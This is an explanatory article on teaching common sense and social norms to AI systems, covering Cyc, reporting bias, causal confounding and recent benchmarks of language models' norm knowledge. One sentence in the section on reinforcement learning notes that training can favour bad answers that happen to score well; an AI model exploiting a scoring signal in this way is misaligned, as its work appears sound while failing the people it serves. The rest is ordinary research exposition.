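# Teaching common sense and social norms to AI systems through curricula

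## Common sense, social norms and the idea of a curriculum

Common sense is the everyday knowledge and judgement about objects, people and situations that people expect nearly every adult to have. A social norm is a standard of acceptable behaviour that members of a group share and uphold by how they react to one another. Children pick up most of both without formal lessons, but builders of artificial intelligence (AI) systems have had to look for other ways to teach them. Since 1950 they have proposed writing the knowledge down, rewarding and correcting behaviour, letting a system practise on simulated people, and using a curriculum, which is a planned set of lessons arranged in stages, as in a school. Most current work concerns large language models, which learn to produce text from very large collections of writing and power chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

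### Common sense

Yejin Choi, a computer scientist who led a project on machine common sense at the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, told Communications of the ACM that common sense is basic practical knowledge and reasoning about everyday situations, and that most ten-year-olds have it. She gave a physical example, that food goes bad if someone leaves the fridge door open too long, and a social one, that if Kate smiles, she is probably happy. A person with common sense also allows for the possibility that Kate is smiling out of politeness. The boundary between common sense and specialised knowledge is imprecise. Ernest Davis of New York University counts the rules of a card game as specialised knowledge, but the fact that people play cards for fun as common sense.

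In February 2026, a Mastodon user asked four chat assistants whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away in order to wash a car. All four recommended walking, which leaves the car at home, and the exchange became a famous example of a failure of physical common sense. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recounts the episode and cites a follow-up test in which only five of 53 models answered correctly across repeated trials. Answering correctly takes no expertise, but it does require noticing that the car has to be at the car wash, a fact so obvious that nobody would think of stating it.

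### Social norms

A visitor who shouts in a library usually breaks no law, but other readers frown, and a librarian may ask him to leave if he goes on. These responses are sanctions, which are penalties for violating a norm and range from a frown or silence to exclusion from the group. The philosophers Setman and Kelly (2020) mention other small-scale norms, such as how close to stand to someone while talking.

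Norms differ from laws in their origin and in how they change. A legislature drafts laws and can repeal them, whereas nobody drafts norms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) likens a system of norms to a grammar, which also separates the acceptable from the unacceptable without anyone having designed it. A norm and a law can cover the same behavior, such as which side of the road people drive on.

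Habits differ from social norms. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri holds that people prefer to follow a social norm on two conditions: they expect others to follow it, and they believe that others think it ought to be followed. Most people's habit of brushing their teeth in the morning doesn't depend on either condition, and they would carry on if everyone else stopped.

People's own preferences and convictions can also differ from what they believe their group expects. In one study from the 1970s, every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but they guessed that only half of other landlords would be. People who misjudge their group in this way may enforce a standard that hardly anyone privately supports.

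Counting what people do is therefore an unreliable way to find out their norms. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull described starving hunters among the Ik who hunted alone so that nobody could expect a share of the catch. An observer would have recorded very little sharing, even though the norm of sharing was why they hunted alone. Researchers call statements about what people do descriptive, and statements about what people expect or permit prescriptive. A machine that learns from records of behaviour can learn descriptive statements directly but has to infer prescriptive ones.

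### Where teaching can happen

Developers can teach a present-day language model at several points, and the differences between them affect what a lesson can achieve.

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer trains a neural network, essentially a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights, to guess the next word or word fragment in a vast body of text. After each batch of guesses, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct continuation more likely. Developers filter this text, but hardly any of it was written to teach social norms to a machine. If the model learns that libraries are quiet, it learns this from novels, complaints and visitor guides that imply it.

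In fine-tuning, the developer continues training the model on a much smaller set of chosen examples, typically requests paired with good answers, and the model learns to produce similar answers. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempt without an example answer to copy, and a person, a second model or a checking program scores the attempt. The score serves as the reward, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. This lets the model find good answers that nobody wrote down, but also bad ones that happen to score well.

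A developer or user can also give the model instructions at the time of use by including them in its input. This does not change the model's weights, so the instructions affect its answers only while they remain in the input.

Such instructions can have large effects. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, put the car-wash question to Claude Sonnet 4.5 twenty times under each of six conditions. With no instructions, the model never gave the right answer. Details about the user's car and where it was parked brought the score to 30%. An instruction to set out the situation, the task, the action and the result before concluding brought it to 85%, probably because writing down the task led the model to state that the car needs washing. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), a follow-up, tested the same instruction on a newer model. On its own, the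 instruction produced 100 correct answers out of 100, but when the experimenters embedded it in longer prompts of the sort used in commercial products, the score fell to 0% in one case and 30% in another. These are small trials of a single question, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but they do suggest that an instruction that works alone can fail inside a longer prompt.

### What a curriculum adds

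A curriculum is a planned set of lessons, tasks or training data, usually in a chosen order. It can apply to any of the training stages just described, and it involves two decisions that people often treat as one.

Suppose a designer wants to teach a model when to speak quietly. She might collect scenes from libraries, hospital wards and football grounds, including one in which shouting in a library is right because the building is on fire. Choosing these scenes is a decision about content, while putting the ordinary library scene before the fire is a separate decision about order. Shuffling the scenes would remove that order but leave her choice of content intact.

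The distinction matters when someone claims that a curriculum works. If a model improves after a staged course, the lessons may account for the whole gain, whatever their order. To credit the order, an experimenter has to give a comparable model the same lessons in random sequence and compare the two. The appeal of staging comes largely from how children learn, and Machine Common Sense, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA, was modelled partly on infant development. Whether machines also benefit from learning in the order children do has to be tested separately.

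### From the child machine to Cyc

The proposal to educate a machine is older than the term "artificial intelligence". The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) asked how to program a computer to pass for a human in written conversation. He produced about a thousand digits of program a day, and estimated that sixty people working at that rate might finish in fifty years, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". He preferred to program something like a child's mind, which he hoped would contain little mechanism and many blank sheets, and then educate it. The experimenter would teach one such machine, see how well it learned, and try another.

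Turing taught a simple child machine a few things by reward and punishment, but he saw that the method was limited. If the teacher can send only rewards and punishments, the amount of information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of signals sent. Turing pointed out that a child who had to discover a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would end up very sore. He therefore also wanted a language in which the teacher could give the machine orders. He doubted that anyone could write rules of conduct for every situation, such as a traffic light that shows red and green together. He was undecided about whether to start with chess or to give the machine good sense organs and teach it spoken English, and he thought researchers should try both.

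Turing divided what forms an adult mind into its initial state, its education, and other experience that doesn't count as education. Pretraining on text looks more like this other experience than like schooling. The question behind today's curriculum proposals is how much deliberate education adds after a machine has had so much other experience.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, planned to teach machines through language. He described his proposed program, the Advice Taker, at a symposium in Teddington in November 1958 and published the paper the following year. McCarthy and Minsky summarised it in an MIT progress report as "a system for instructing the computer in declarative, as well as imperative, sentences". Unlike an imperative, a declarative sentence only states a fact, so the machine has to work out what to do about it. In McCarthy's example, a man at his desk at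 home wants to get to the airport, and the program should conclude that he must walk to the car and then drive. McCarthy hoped that people could improve such a program by telling it facts, without knowing how it worked inside. The Advice Taker remained largely a design, which did not specify who would supply the facts.

Douglas Lenat's project Cyc, which set out to supply a computer with everyday knowledge, began in July 1984 at an American research consortium and later moved to his company, Cycorp. Its staff wrote this knowledge in formal logic, one statement at a time, and a program called an inference engine derived conclusions from the statements. Lenat hoped that once the system had enough of them, it could learn much of the rest by itself. By 2002 the work had cost 60 million dollars and taken 600 person-years, a fifth of the labour Turing had estimated, and by 2017 the knowledge base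 held about 24.5 million statements. The staff divided these into compartments, each of which had to be free of contradictions even though the whole was not. Cyc's users included the Cleveland Clinic, which used it to query information about heart and chest surgery. The machine-learning researcher Pedro Domingos nonetheless called Cyc a "catastrophic failure" because it always needed more hand-written input.

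Choi concluded that the approach was expensive, slow and very brittle. A brittle system handles the cases its writers foresaw and fails on others. The rule "birds fly" needs an exception for penguins and another for birds with broken wings, and somebody has to think of each one. Choi's own group paid large numbers of online workers to write down everyday causes and effects in ordinary English, then trained neural networks on what they wrote, along with news, blogs and novels. The resulting system was given a sentence it had not seen before, "Alex drives his sister to the mall". It inferred that Alex might want to be helpful and that he first had to start the car, although nobody had entered those facts.

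Choi was describing a rival method, so her account calls for some caution, but the spread of language models supports it on cost and coverage. A disadvantage of learning from data is that an engineer can't delete a false statement from a model's weights as they could from Cyc, because the weights contain no comparable line. Turing anticipated this when he wrote that the teacher of a learning machine would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it.

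### Knowing, applying and learning

A claim that a system "has" common sense or "understands" a norm may refer to any of three abilities. A system knows a norm if it correctly answers questions about it, such as whether people may shout in a library. It applies the norm unprompted if it follows it while doing some other task. It can learn a new norm if it can enter a group with unfamiliar rules and work out what they are.

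AI models can state a simple physical fact correctly when asked and still fail to apply it in a task. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 1,145 requests that rest on an impossible premise, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and include numbers that invite calculation. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, identified the problem and declined in 54.8% of cases, and eight models stayed below 30%. The team selected requests that a strong model had already got wrong, so these figures don't measure everyday failure rates. In some answers, a model pointed out the problem and then did the task anyway, as GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, did on 44% of the items. When the team took such answers from four models and asked about the underlying fact again without the surrounding task, more than 90% of the new answers were right.

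Wu and colleagues conclude that the models have the knowledge but fail to use it. This conclusion is sound for the answers where they re-asked the model, but they did so only where it had already noticed something wrong. In 29% to 60% of all answers, the same four models showed no sign of noticing, and in some of those the knowledge may have been missing.

A correct answer can also mislead, because a model that has merely learned to favour driving will get the original question right. The same model will be wrong about someone who is going to the car wash to buy a gift card and should walk. Li and colleagues built 100 pairs of this type, in which a small edit removes the hidden requirement, and human raters confirmed that the edit reverses the sensible choice. All ten models they tested, as they stood in July 2026, behaved as if the requirement still held after the edit in 12% to 39% of trials,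 compared with about 10% for the raters. Claude Opus 4.6 was right every time the requirement applied and wrong 18% of the time when it did not. Common sense includes recognising when a requirement or norm does not apply, such as the norm of silence in a burning library.

Neither experiment tests the ability to learn new norms. People show this ability whenever they change group or status, as when a student joins the faculty and has to meet different expectations. They learn what is expected from other people's reactions, an ability that some researchers call normative competence. Wide knowledge of existing norms may help a machine learn those of a new group by suggesting what to look for. It could equally hinder learning if the machine treats the new group like those described in its training data and stops using people's reactions as evidence.

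## What observing data supplies and what it leaves out

Before writing lessons for a model, a designer has to find out what it has already learned from its data, since a lesson on something it already knows is wasted. Observation means learning from recorded data without acting, asking questions or receiving corrections. Present-day language models learn a great deal this way, and they estimate average American opinion on everyday manners better than almost any single American does. But people rarely write down what everyone knows, and common behaviour may not be acceptable to others. Records of behaviour alone don't separate causes from correlations. A model may also have learned a fact and still fail to use it.

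### What people leave unsaid

Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, use the term reporting bias for the mismatch between how common something is and how often people write about it. They examined the output of KNEXT, a program that extracts general statements from books, newspapers, Wikipedia and blogs. KNEXT had found more than 900,000 instances of the statement that a person may have eyes, but fewer than 1,600 of the statement that a person may have a spleen. Anyone who learned about the human body from these counts would wrongly conclude that few people have spleens.

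The bias affects actions as well as body parts. In about a trillion words of web text from around 2006, "murdered" occurs almost four times as often as "breathed", and "was late" fifteen times as often as "was on time". In the United States that year, motorcycles crashed about once every 122,000 miles and aeroplanes about once every 80 million miles, yet plane crashes appear in the text more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes.

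Gordon and Van Durme trace the bias to two habits. The philosopher Paul Grice observed that people try to say as much as the listener needs and no more, so they leave out whatever the listener can fill in. For example, people who write that they paid for a book don't add that they then owned it. People also prefer to write about what interests them, so they write about murder more than breathing. Some knowledge hardly appears in text because people have it before they can talk, such as that a solid object can't be in two places at once, or that you can't grab something that is out of reach. The fact that a car has to be at the car wash is much the same kind of knowledge.

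Text can reveal facts that people don't state. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that a person has two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" makes sense only if dropped glasses usually break. Gordon and Van Durme proposed searching for such sentences. A network trained to predict the next word learns some of these facts without a deliberate search, because learning something about glass helps it predict the word "but".

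Experiments on colour suggest that larger networks make better use of these traces. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) reported that the language models of the time amplified the reporting bias about the colours of objects, by about 5% on average for objects that come in a single colour. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues put similar questions to much larger models, such as GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (2022), and concluded that very large models can overcome this form of the bias. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) reported that models correctly gave impossible events a low probability, because text hardly ever mentions them. The models had more difficulty telling likely events from unlikely ones, because people write about unusual events at length and take the usual ones for granted.

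Larger scale has helped less for models that learn from images and their captions. A person who photographs two pets writes "a cat and a dog", not "a cat left of a dog", and almost never mentions what is absent. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) estimates that only 0.1% of captions in a collection of about two billion web images describe where one thing is relative to another. The paper also compares 32 versions of one family of models that differ in size and amount of training data. Larger scale helped with counting, helped very slightly with negation, and didn't help with spatial or temporal relations.

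Asking people for the missing information worked better. Kamath and colleagues paid workers to caption the same 100 photographs under different instructions. Between 2 and 12 captions in 100 contained a real negation when workers followed the instructions from three existing datasets, compared with 52 when the instructions asked for negations. The workers supplied only what the instructions named; asking for counts, for example, produced no extra negations. Someone therefore has to identify each kind of missing information before asking workers for it.

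The model improved less than the captions did. The team fine-tuned one model on about 26,000 examples, 39% of which involved counting, and its counting score rose from 49.8% to 54.4%. Training on the same amount of ordinary data instead raised it to 50.7%. The models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, and the best commercial ones did much better than the open ones. OpenAI's o1 scored about 97% on both spatial and temporal questions, but only 65% on negation. OpenAI doesn't publish its training data, so outsiders can't tell whether scale or deliberate collection made the difference.

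### Common behaviour and permitted behaviour

Suppose 70 of 100 students copy their homework from a friend. That figure alone can't show whether the teacher forbids copying or encourages students to share answers.

To learn whether a behavior breaks a norm, a model needs evidence about how people react to it. If copying is against the rules, students hide it, the teacher takes off marks, and the school warns against it in its handbook. Text contains many such reactions, including complaints, apologies, excuses and advice columns, so a language model has better evidence than, for example, a robot that learns from silent video of what people do. The language model still has to treat the reactions as evidence about the norm rather than as more events to count.

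Reporting bias makes simple counting even less reliable. If "was late" outnumbers "was on time" by fifteen to one, a learner that equates frequency with acceptability will conclude that lateness is the custom. People mention lateness so often partly because they expect each other to be on time. A learner that also notices the apologies next to these mentions can learn that norm from the same sentences.

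A model that knows copying is forbidden may still copy, because pretraining rewards it for predicting what people do, not for doing what they approve of. For example, the accurate continuation of a story about a lazy student may well be that he copies.

### Cause and correlation

Recorded behaviour can also mislead a learner about the effects of its own actions. For example, a hypothetical log covers 200 visits to people's homes, half by close friends of the host and half by strangers. The log records whether the guest took a drink from the fridge without asking and whether the host was warm towards the guest afterwards.

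| Guests | Opened the fridge: host warm | Did not open it: host warm |
|---|---|---|
| Close friends | 72 of 80 (90%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Strangers | 6 of 20 (30%) | 40 of 80 (50%) |
| All guests | 78 of 100 (78%) | 58 of 100 (58%) |

The upper rows show that friends get the same welcome whether or not they open the fridge, while strangers who open it are 20 percentage points less likely to get a warm reception. In the bottom row, which combines the two groups, opening the fridge goes with a gain of 20 points. This total would mislead a guest deciding whether to open the fridge, because friends open it more often and hosts are warmer to friends anyway.

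If the log records who is a friend, a learner can find this out by comparing friends with friends and non-friends with non-friends. If it doesn't, the learner has only the bottom row, and a log of 20,000 visits would show the same percentages more precisely. That row fits equally well with a world in which hosts love guests who help themselves. A researcher could distinguish the two worlds with an experiment, tossing a coin for each guest and telling those who get heads to open the fridge and the others to leave it shut. Each group would then be about half friends, and hosts would be warm to roughly 60% of those who opened it and 70% of those who didn't. Opening the fridge therefore makes a warm response less likely on average, even though the two are positively correlated in the log.

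Most recorded behaviour comes from people who already belong to a group, whereas a newcomer is still a stranger to it. A model that learns from these records can therefore copy behaviour that the group accepts from its members but not from a newcomer like the model.

### Learning to experiment from recorded experiments

Some researchers have cited this problem as a fundamental limit on machines that learn only from recorded data. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) accept that observation alone gives correlations but dispute how much this limits a learner. Recorded data can include other people's experiments, and a learner might pick up from them how to experiment. Lampinen and colleagues compare this to a reader who learns to be a scientist from a textbook about past discoveries and then runs new experiments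 successfully.

Their formal argument divides a task into two stages. In the first, the learner changes each variable in a system in turn and watches what happens to the others. Because this routine is fixed, the learner can learn it by imitation and repeat it on a system it has never seen. By the end, it has all the information it needs about that system's causes. In the second stage, the learner uses this information to reach a goal, a skill it could in principle also learn from examples. The argument requires only that the learner can act when it meets the new system, even though it never acted during training.

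They tested the argument on small artificial systems of five variables, A to E, whose causal links changed in every episode. An expert program changed each variable once, worked out the links, and then made the best change for increasing a chosen variable. A neural network learned only to reproduce the expert's recorded moves. In the training records, D never influenced E, even indirectly. In the test systems, E depended most strongly on a path that ran through D, so a network that relied on the patterns in its training records would have chosen badly. The network still came close to the best possible reward, and its choices matched the expert's better than they matched any of four simpler rules, two of which used only correlations.

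In a harder version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered, and the network learned to experiment on just those five, even when that combination was missing from its training records. The team also gave a language model, Chinchilla, a prompt with a few examples of experimentation, along with explanations and reasoning. Chinchilla, which had been trained only to predict the next word, extended the strategy to new cases. In another task, the possible causes always occurred together in the records, so the records alone couldn't show which one mattered, but verbal explanations helped networks generalise correctly.

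These results show that passive training can produce a learner that discovers causes, but not that ordinary text is enough. The expert in the five-variable task behaved optimally, and the network had so many of its records that it never saw the same episode twice. Experiments are also riskier in social life, where a guest who tried every possible liberty in turn, as the expert tried every variable, would soon lose the host's goodwill. Asking about the fridge is usually a safer experiment than opening it, and a social curriculum would have to teach when each is appropriate.

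### Predicting what Americans find appropriate

The strongest evidence that AI systems can learn a lot about social norms from observing data comes from Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*. They combined 37 kinds of behaviour, such as laughing, reading and spitting, with 15 situations, such as a bus, a church and a job interview, to make 555 scenarios. The participants, also 555 in number and all in the United States, each rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to estimate the average American rating of every scenario to two decimal places, and averaged five answers for each.

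GPT-4.5's estimates missed the human averages by 0.68 points on average, a smaller error than that of any of the 555 participants. They accounted for 89% of the variation between scenarios. The estimates included decimals, which gave the model a slight advantage over participants, who could answer only in whole numbers. After the researchers rounded its answers, the model still beat 553 participants.

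Three later models also did well. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an average error of 0.76 and beat 99.5% of participants, GPT-5 had an error of 0.81 and beat 99.1%, and Claude Sonnet 4 had an error of 0.87 and beat 98.0%. With whole-number answers, these shares fell to 98.7%, 97.8% and 96.0%. GPT-5 was less accurate than the older GPT-4.5 by this measure, although its estimates tracked differences between scenarios slightly better.

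The largest errors show where knowledge of words may be a poor guide to what people do. GPT-4.5 rated reading in church at 2.73, while people rated it at 6.43, probably because they thought of hymn books and scripture. It rated waving to a friend in one's own room at 3.02, against a human average of 7.72. It also rated running at a football game as much more acceptable than people did, at 7.77 against 4.55. The later models corrected some of these errors and made others worse. Claude Sonnet 4 was almost exactly right about waving but rated reading in class nearly six points too low.

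On five of the ten scenarios that GPT-4.5 misjudged most, all four models erred in the same direction. For example, they rated mumbling at the movies too harshly, although it is one of the more considerate ways to talk during a film, and kissing there too leniently. Strimling and colleagues suggest that books and films show many romantic scenes in cinemas but leave out how they annoy the people sitting behind. If so, the models treat behaviour that is common in fiction as acceptable in real life. This explanation is a guess, but across the whole set of scenarios the models tended to err in the same direction as one another, as one would expect if the errors came from similar training text.

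The main comparison between the models and the people is weaker than it sounds, because the models estimated the average rating while the participants gave their own. If half of all raters give a scenario 3 and the other half give it 7, the average is 5, and every rater misses it by two points, even one who knows exactly how opinion divides. A model that answers 5 has no error. Some of the models' advantage therefore comes from being asked for the average.

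Strimling and colleagues reply that a rating of appropriateness is largely a person's estimate of a shared standard, which would make the two tasks similar. They also recommend giving people the same task as the models, but people wouldn't necessarily do better at it. In the 1970s study of landlords and unmarried couples, the landlords' own views were a better guide to the group's views than their guesses about the group were.

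This is also not a pure test of observation, because the four models are commercial products, which developers normally fine-tune with human feedback after pretraining. Feedback on which answers people like could teach a model something about manners. A clean test would put the same 555 questions to a model without this fine-tuning, like Chinchilla in the causal experiments. The scenarios also extend a 1974 study whose published ratings may be in the training text. A model that learned from those ratings would still have learned by observation, but from a survey of norms rather than everyday writing.

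The study shows that finished models in 2025 knew average American opinion on ordinary behaviour very well. A curriculum for such models would gain little by teaching that people dislike shouting in church, and more by teaching the exceptions and norms that are local or newer than the data. The study didn't test whether the models follow these norms while doing other tasks, or whether they know opinion in other countries as well.

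### Observation without words

Text helps a learner by dividing a scene into parts and naming them. A sentence about shouting in a library, for example, already separates the place, the person and the action. *BabyTheorist* (Baek, Baek et al., 2026) tested learning from observation without this help.

Their learners see pairs of small coloured grids, one from before a change and one from after. A hidden program makes the change in one or more steps, each of which selects an object and changes it, for instance by rotating the topmost shape. The learner never sees the program or a list of possible operations, so it has to discover operations such as rotation from the pairs alone. There are eight levels, and the programs tend to get longer from one to the next. At each level, the learner can train on 250,000 pairs and then takes a test of 10,000 puzzles. Each puzzle gives it two to five example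 pairs made by the same program and a new grid to change in the same way. It must solve 80% of the puzzles to go on. It also takes the test before training, and skips the training if it passes.

The benchmark has four versions: one object with a fixed set of operations; one object with new operations at Levels 2, 4 and 6; two objects with a fixed set; and three objects with new operations. The table shows the level at which each learner stopped. For learners that stopped at Level 1, it also shows the share of puzzles they solved.

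| Learner | One object, fixed set | One object, growing set | Two objects | Three objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer that predicts the grid square by square | Level 1 (6.7%) | Level 1 (7.3%) | Level 1 (7.7%) | Level 1 (9.3%) |
| Network that sums up each change in a string of numbers | Level 1 (15.9%) | Level 1 (16.7%) | Level 1 (10.5%) | Level 1 (5.6%) |
| The same, adjusted to each puzzle's examples | Level 1 (16.8%) | Level 1 (17.9%) | Level 1 (8.7%) | Level 1 (5.6%) |
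| Similar network with a separate string for each object | not tested | not tested | Level 1 (3.2%) | Level 1 (10.7%) |
| Network that picks one code per change from a learned list | Level 1 (52.5%) | Level 1 (54.5%) | Level 1 (16.1%) | Level 1 (8.5%) |
| NEO, which combines several learned codes in sequence | Level 2 | Level 2 | Level 1 (36.7%) | Level 1 (22.6%) |
| GPT-OSS 120B | Level 1 (59%) | Level 1 (52%) | Level 1 (15%) | Level 1 (15%) |
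| Qwen 3.5 27B | Level 1 (8%) | Level 1 (8%) | Level 1 (4%) | Level 1 (6%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Level 1 (58%) | Level 1 (64%) | Level 1 (51%) | Level 1 (52%) |
| Planner that receives the operations | passed all eight | Level 6 | Level 4 | Level 1 (52.5%) |

No learner that had to discover the operations got beyond Level 2. The three language models at the bottom of the table are a separate category because they never trained on the grids. Their scores measure how well they infer a rule from a few examples, and they answered only 100 puzzles per level. GPT-5.6 Sol also tried the later levels as an extra exercise and solved 30% to 40% of the Level 8 puzzles.

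The designers gave the planner in the last row the full list of operations and ways of selecting objects, plus a program that carried them out exactly, so it only had to find the right combination. With one object and a fixed set of operations, it passed all eight levels. Most of its early success came from the list, because its search procedure solved about 85% of Level 1 puzzles with one object before the planner had learned anything. With three objects, it failed Level 1 even with the list because there were too many combinations to search. Not having the list therefore accounts for much of the difficulty in the simple versions, but not all of it in the complicated ones.

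Some failures occurred because the examples fit more than one rule. In one puzzle, NEO changed the rightmost object when it should have changed the first one in reading order. Both rules selected the same object in every example pair but different objects in the test grid. Similarly, a child who has seen people whisper only in libraries might conclude that the rule is about books. Training was supposed to teach NEO which kinds of selection this world uses, but on the simplest two-object puzzles it made the right change to the wrong object about a quarter of the time.

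Other failures involved changes with several steps. One network rotated a shape but failed to flip it. In selected cases like this, the researchers showed the network the result of each step in the examples, and it then got the whole change right. It could represent every step, but it couldn't separate them when it saw only the beginning and the end.

Coloured grids are very different from social situations, and the networks were small enough to train within a day on two consumer graphics cards, so larger ones might do better. Still, the results suggest one reason why language models learn so much about norms from observation alone. The people who wrote their training text had already decided what counts as an action and named it.

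### Knowledge that goes unused

Wu and colleagues used impossible requests to show that models can know a fact and not use it. In *BrainBench*, Tang (2026) looked for similar failures using 100 questions meant to be trivial for any adult, five in each of 20 categories. One asks whether someone whose boat needs repairs should walk or sail to a repair dock 100 metres along the shore. Another asks whether someone whose internet connection is down should google the problem or call the provider. The models received the questions without instructions or examples, and a language model judge scored their answers.

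The best of eight models, Claude Opus 4.6 in a mode that reasons at length before answering, got 80.3% right. GPT-5.4 scored 70.7% in its ordinary mode, and the older GPT-4o scored 39.7%. When the same questions were asked repeatedly, the best model answered only 74% of them correctly every time. Accuracy averaged 40% in the hardest categories, which were questions like the one about the boat and questions about what someone can see from a given position. It averaged 56.7% on questions in which a remark is really a request or sarcasm.

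Tang concludes that the models have the relevant knowledge but fail to apply it. They have learned that walking suits short distances, which is nearly always true, and they follow that habit even though the boat has to be at the dock. Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, describe similar failures across many experiments, in which models keep to a learned pattern after the context has changed. Their survey also reports that models often judge the same norm differently when someone rewords the question, which a missing fact alone would not easily explain.

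BrainBench supports the diagnosis only indirectly. Unlike Wu and colleagues, Tang didn't ask the models about the underlying facts separately. The best indirect evidence is that extra reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on requests and sarcasm by 33 points, since reasoning longer can't add facts the model lacked. However, extra reasoning lowered its score by 20 points on questions that depend on the scope of a word. Both changes are based on very few answers. The paper describes ten runs per question, but its totals of 300 answers per model imply three. That leaves 15 answers per category, so the gain was five answers and the loss was three.

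There is also no human baseline, so nobody has shown that people would score close to 100%. No model ever answered three of the questions correctly, and for those a missing fact or a badly worded question is as plausible an explanation as a failure to apply what the model knows. The scores are for models available in March 2026 and could go out of date quickly, given that GPT-5.4 scored 31 points higher than GPT-4o. The questions are also now public, so later models may have trained on them.

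Someone planning lessons can check whether a model already has a fact by asking for it on its own. If the model can say that a boat must be at the dock before anyone can repair it, adding another sentence saying so to the training data will probably change little. The model needs practice on cases where the usual answer is wrong, mixed with cases where it is right, so that it doesn't learn to give the unusual answer every time.

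## Teaching by stating rules and reasons

Practice can't help a model with a norm it has never encountered. If a club bans telephones from its dining room, the quickest way to teach a newcomer the rule is to state it, rather than let them learn it from repeated disapproval. Researchers have turned single sentences into formal logic, trained models on hundreds of thousands of written judgements, and trained them on long documents that give principles and the reasons behind them. These methods all depend on the teacher thinking of what needs to be said and being right about it.

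### From a sentence to a belief

*Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (Olson and Forbus, 2022) describes a program that learns norms from plain English and distinguishes what people do from what they ought to do.

Suppose someone tells it, "Do not eat on the bus." A parser works out the grammar and links the words to concepts in a large store of everyday knowledge, divided into compartments like Cyc's. Hand-written rules then search the result for a sign that the sentence introduces a norm, which here is the negative command. Next they look for a human action and, if there is one, a place. This search also settles some ambiguities. In "You can run in the park", the rules expect a human action, so they discard the sense of "run" that applies to water. The program stores what it finds in a record with four slots:

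- Behaviour: eating
- Context: bus
- Evaluation: impermissible
- Prevalence: empty

The sentence "People rarely eat on the bus" would fill the prevalence slot and leave the evaluation slot empty. Because the two slots are separate, the program can record both that stealing is impermissible and that people sometimes steal.

The evaluation is obligatory, optional or impermissible. "Should", "must" and bare commands such as "Sit in church" count as obligatory, "can" and "may" as optional, and the negative forms as impermissible. Treating "can" as optional relies on Grice's observation that people generally say as much as they need to, so a speaker who thought eating on the bus was compulsory would have said "must".

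If the program already has a record for the same behaviour and place, it adds the new sentence as evidence. It weighs the evidence with Dempster-Shafer theory, which lets a learner leave part of its belief uncommitted. A learner that trusts a speaker to degree 0.6 assigns 0.6 of its belief to what the speaker said and the other 0.4 to "any of the three", meaning it doesn't know which applies.

Dempster's rule combines two speakers' evidence by multiplying each part of one's evidence by each part of the other's. For example, a learner might trust Ann to degree 0.6 and Ben to degree 0.7. Ann says eating on the bus is impermissible, and Ben either agrees or says it is optional.

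| Parts combined | Product | If Ben agrees | If Ben says "optional" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's statement, Ben's statement | 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 | impermissible | contradiction |
| Ann's statement, Ben's uncommitted part | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 | impermissible | impermissible |
| Ann's uncommitted part, Ben's statement | 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 | impermissible | optional |
| Both uncommitted parts | 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 | uncommitted | uncommitted |

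If they agree, the first three products add up to a belief of 0.88 that eating is impermissible, and 0.12 stays uncommitted. If they disagree, the rule discards the contradictory 0.42 and divides the other products by the 0.58 that remains. This gives 0.31 for impermissible, 0.48 for optional and 0.21 uncommitted. In symbols, the combined weight of an answer C is

m(C) = Σ m₁(A) × m₂(B) / (1 − K),

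where the sum covers every pair A and B whose overlap is exactly C, and K is the total weight of the pairs that have no overlap.

The learner's confidence in an answer is a range. The lower end is the evidence for the answer, and the upper end adds whatever evidence doesn't contradict it. For "impermissible", the range is 0.88 to 1 if Ann and Ben agree, and 0.31 to 0.52 if they don't. The program accepts a norm when the midpoint of its range is at least 0.9. When Ann and Ben agree, the midpoint is 0.94, so the program accepts the norm, although neither person's answer would have been enough alone. When they disagree, the program accepts neither answer.

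The published program gives every sentence a weight of 0.9, regardless of who the teacher is, so a single unopposed sentence is enough for acceptance. Olson and Forbus describe a learner that is told by a bus driver and a sign that it may eat on the bus, by two friends that it shouldn't, and by a stranger that it should. It ends up with about 0.48 on optional, 0.48 on impermissible and 0.04 on obligatory. Almost nothing stays uncommitted, so the ranges are very narrow even though the teachers disagree. A narrow range therefore means that the learner has heard a lot, not that its teachers agree. The driver's statement also counts no more than the stranger's, and the two friends count as separate sources even if one is only repeating the other.

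In a test on 235 sentences, the program built a record for all 100 that stated a norm and ignored 131 of the 135 that didn't, such as "Karli yelled in the library". It then correctly answered all 94 questions about the norms, though the questions had to fit two fixed patterns. These scores show that the program accurately records what people tell it, but the test didn't measure whether it could follow a norm or work out one that nobody had stated.

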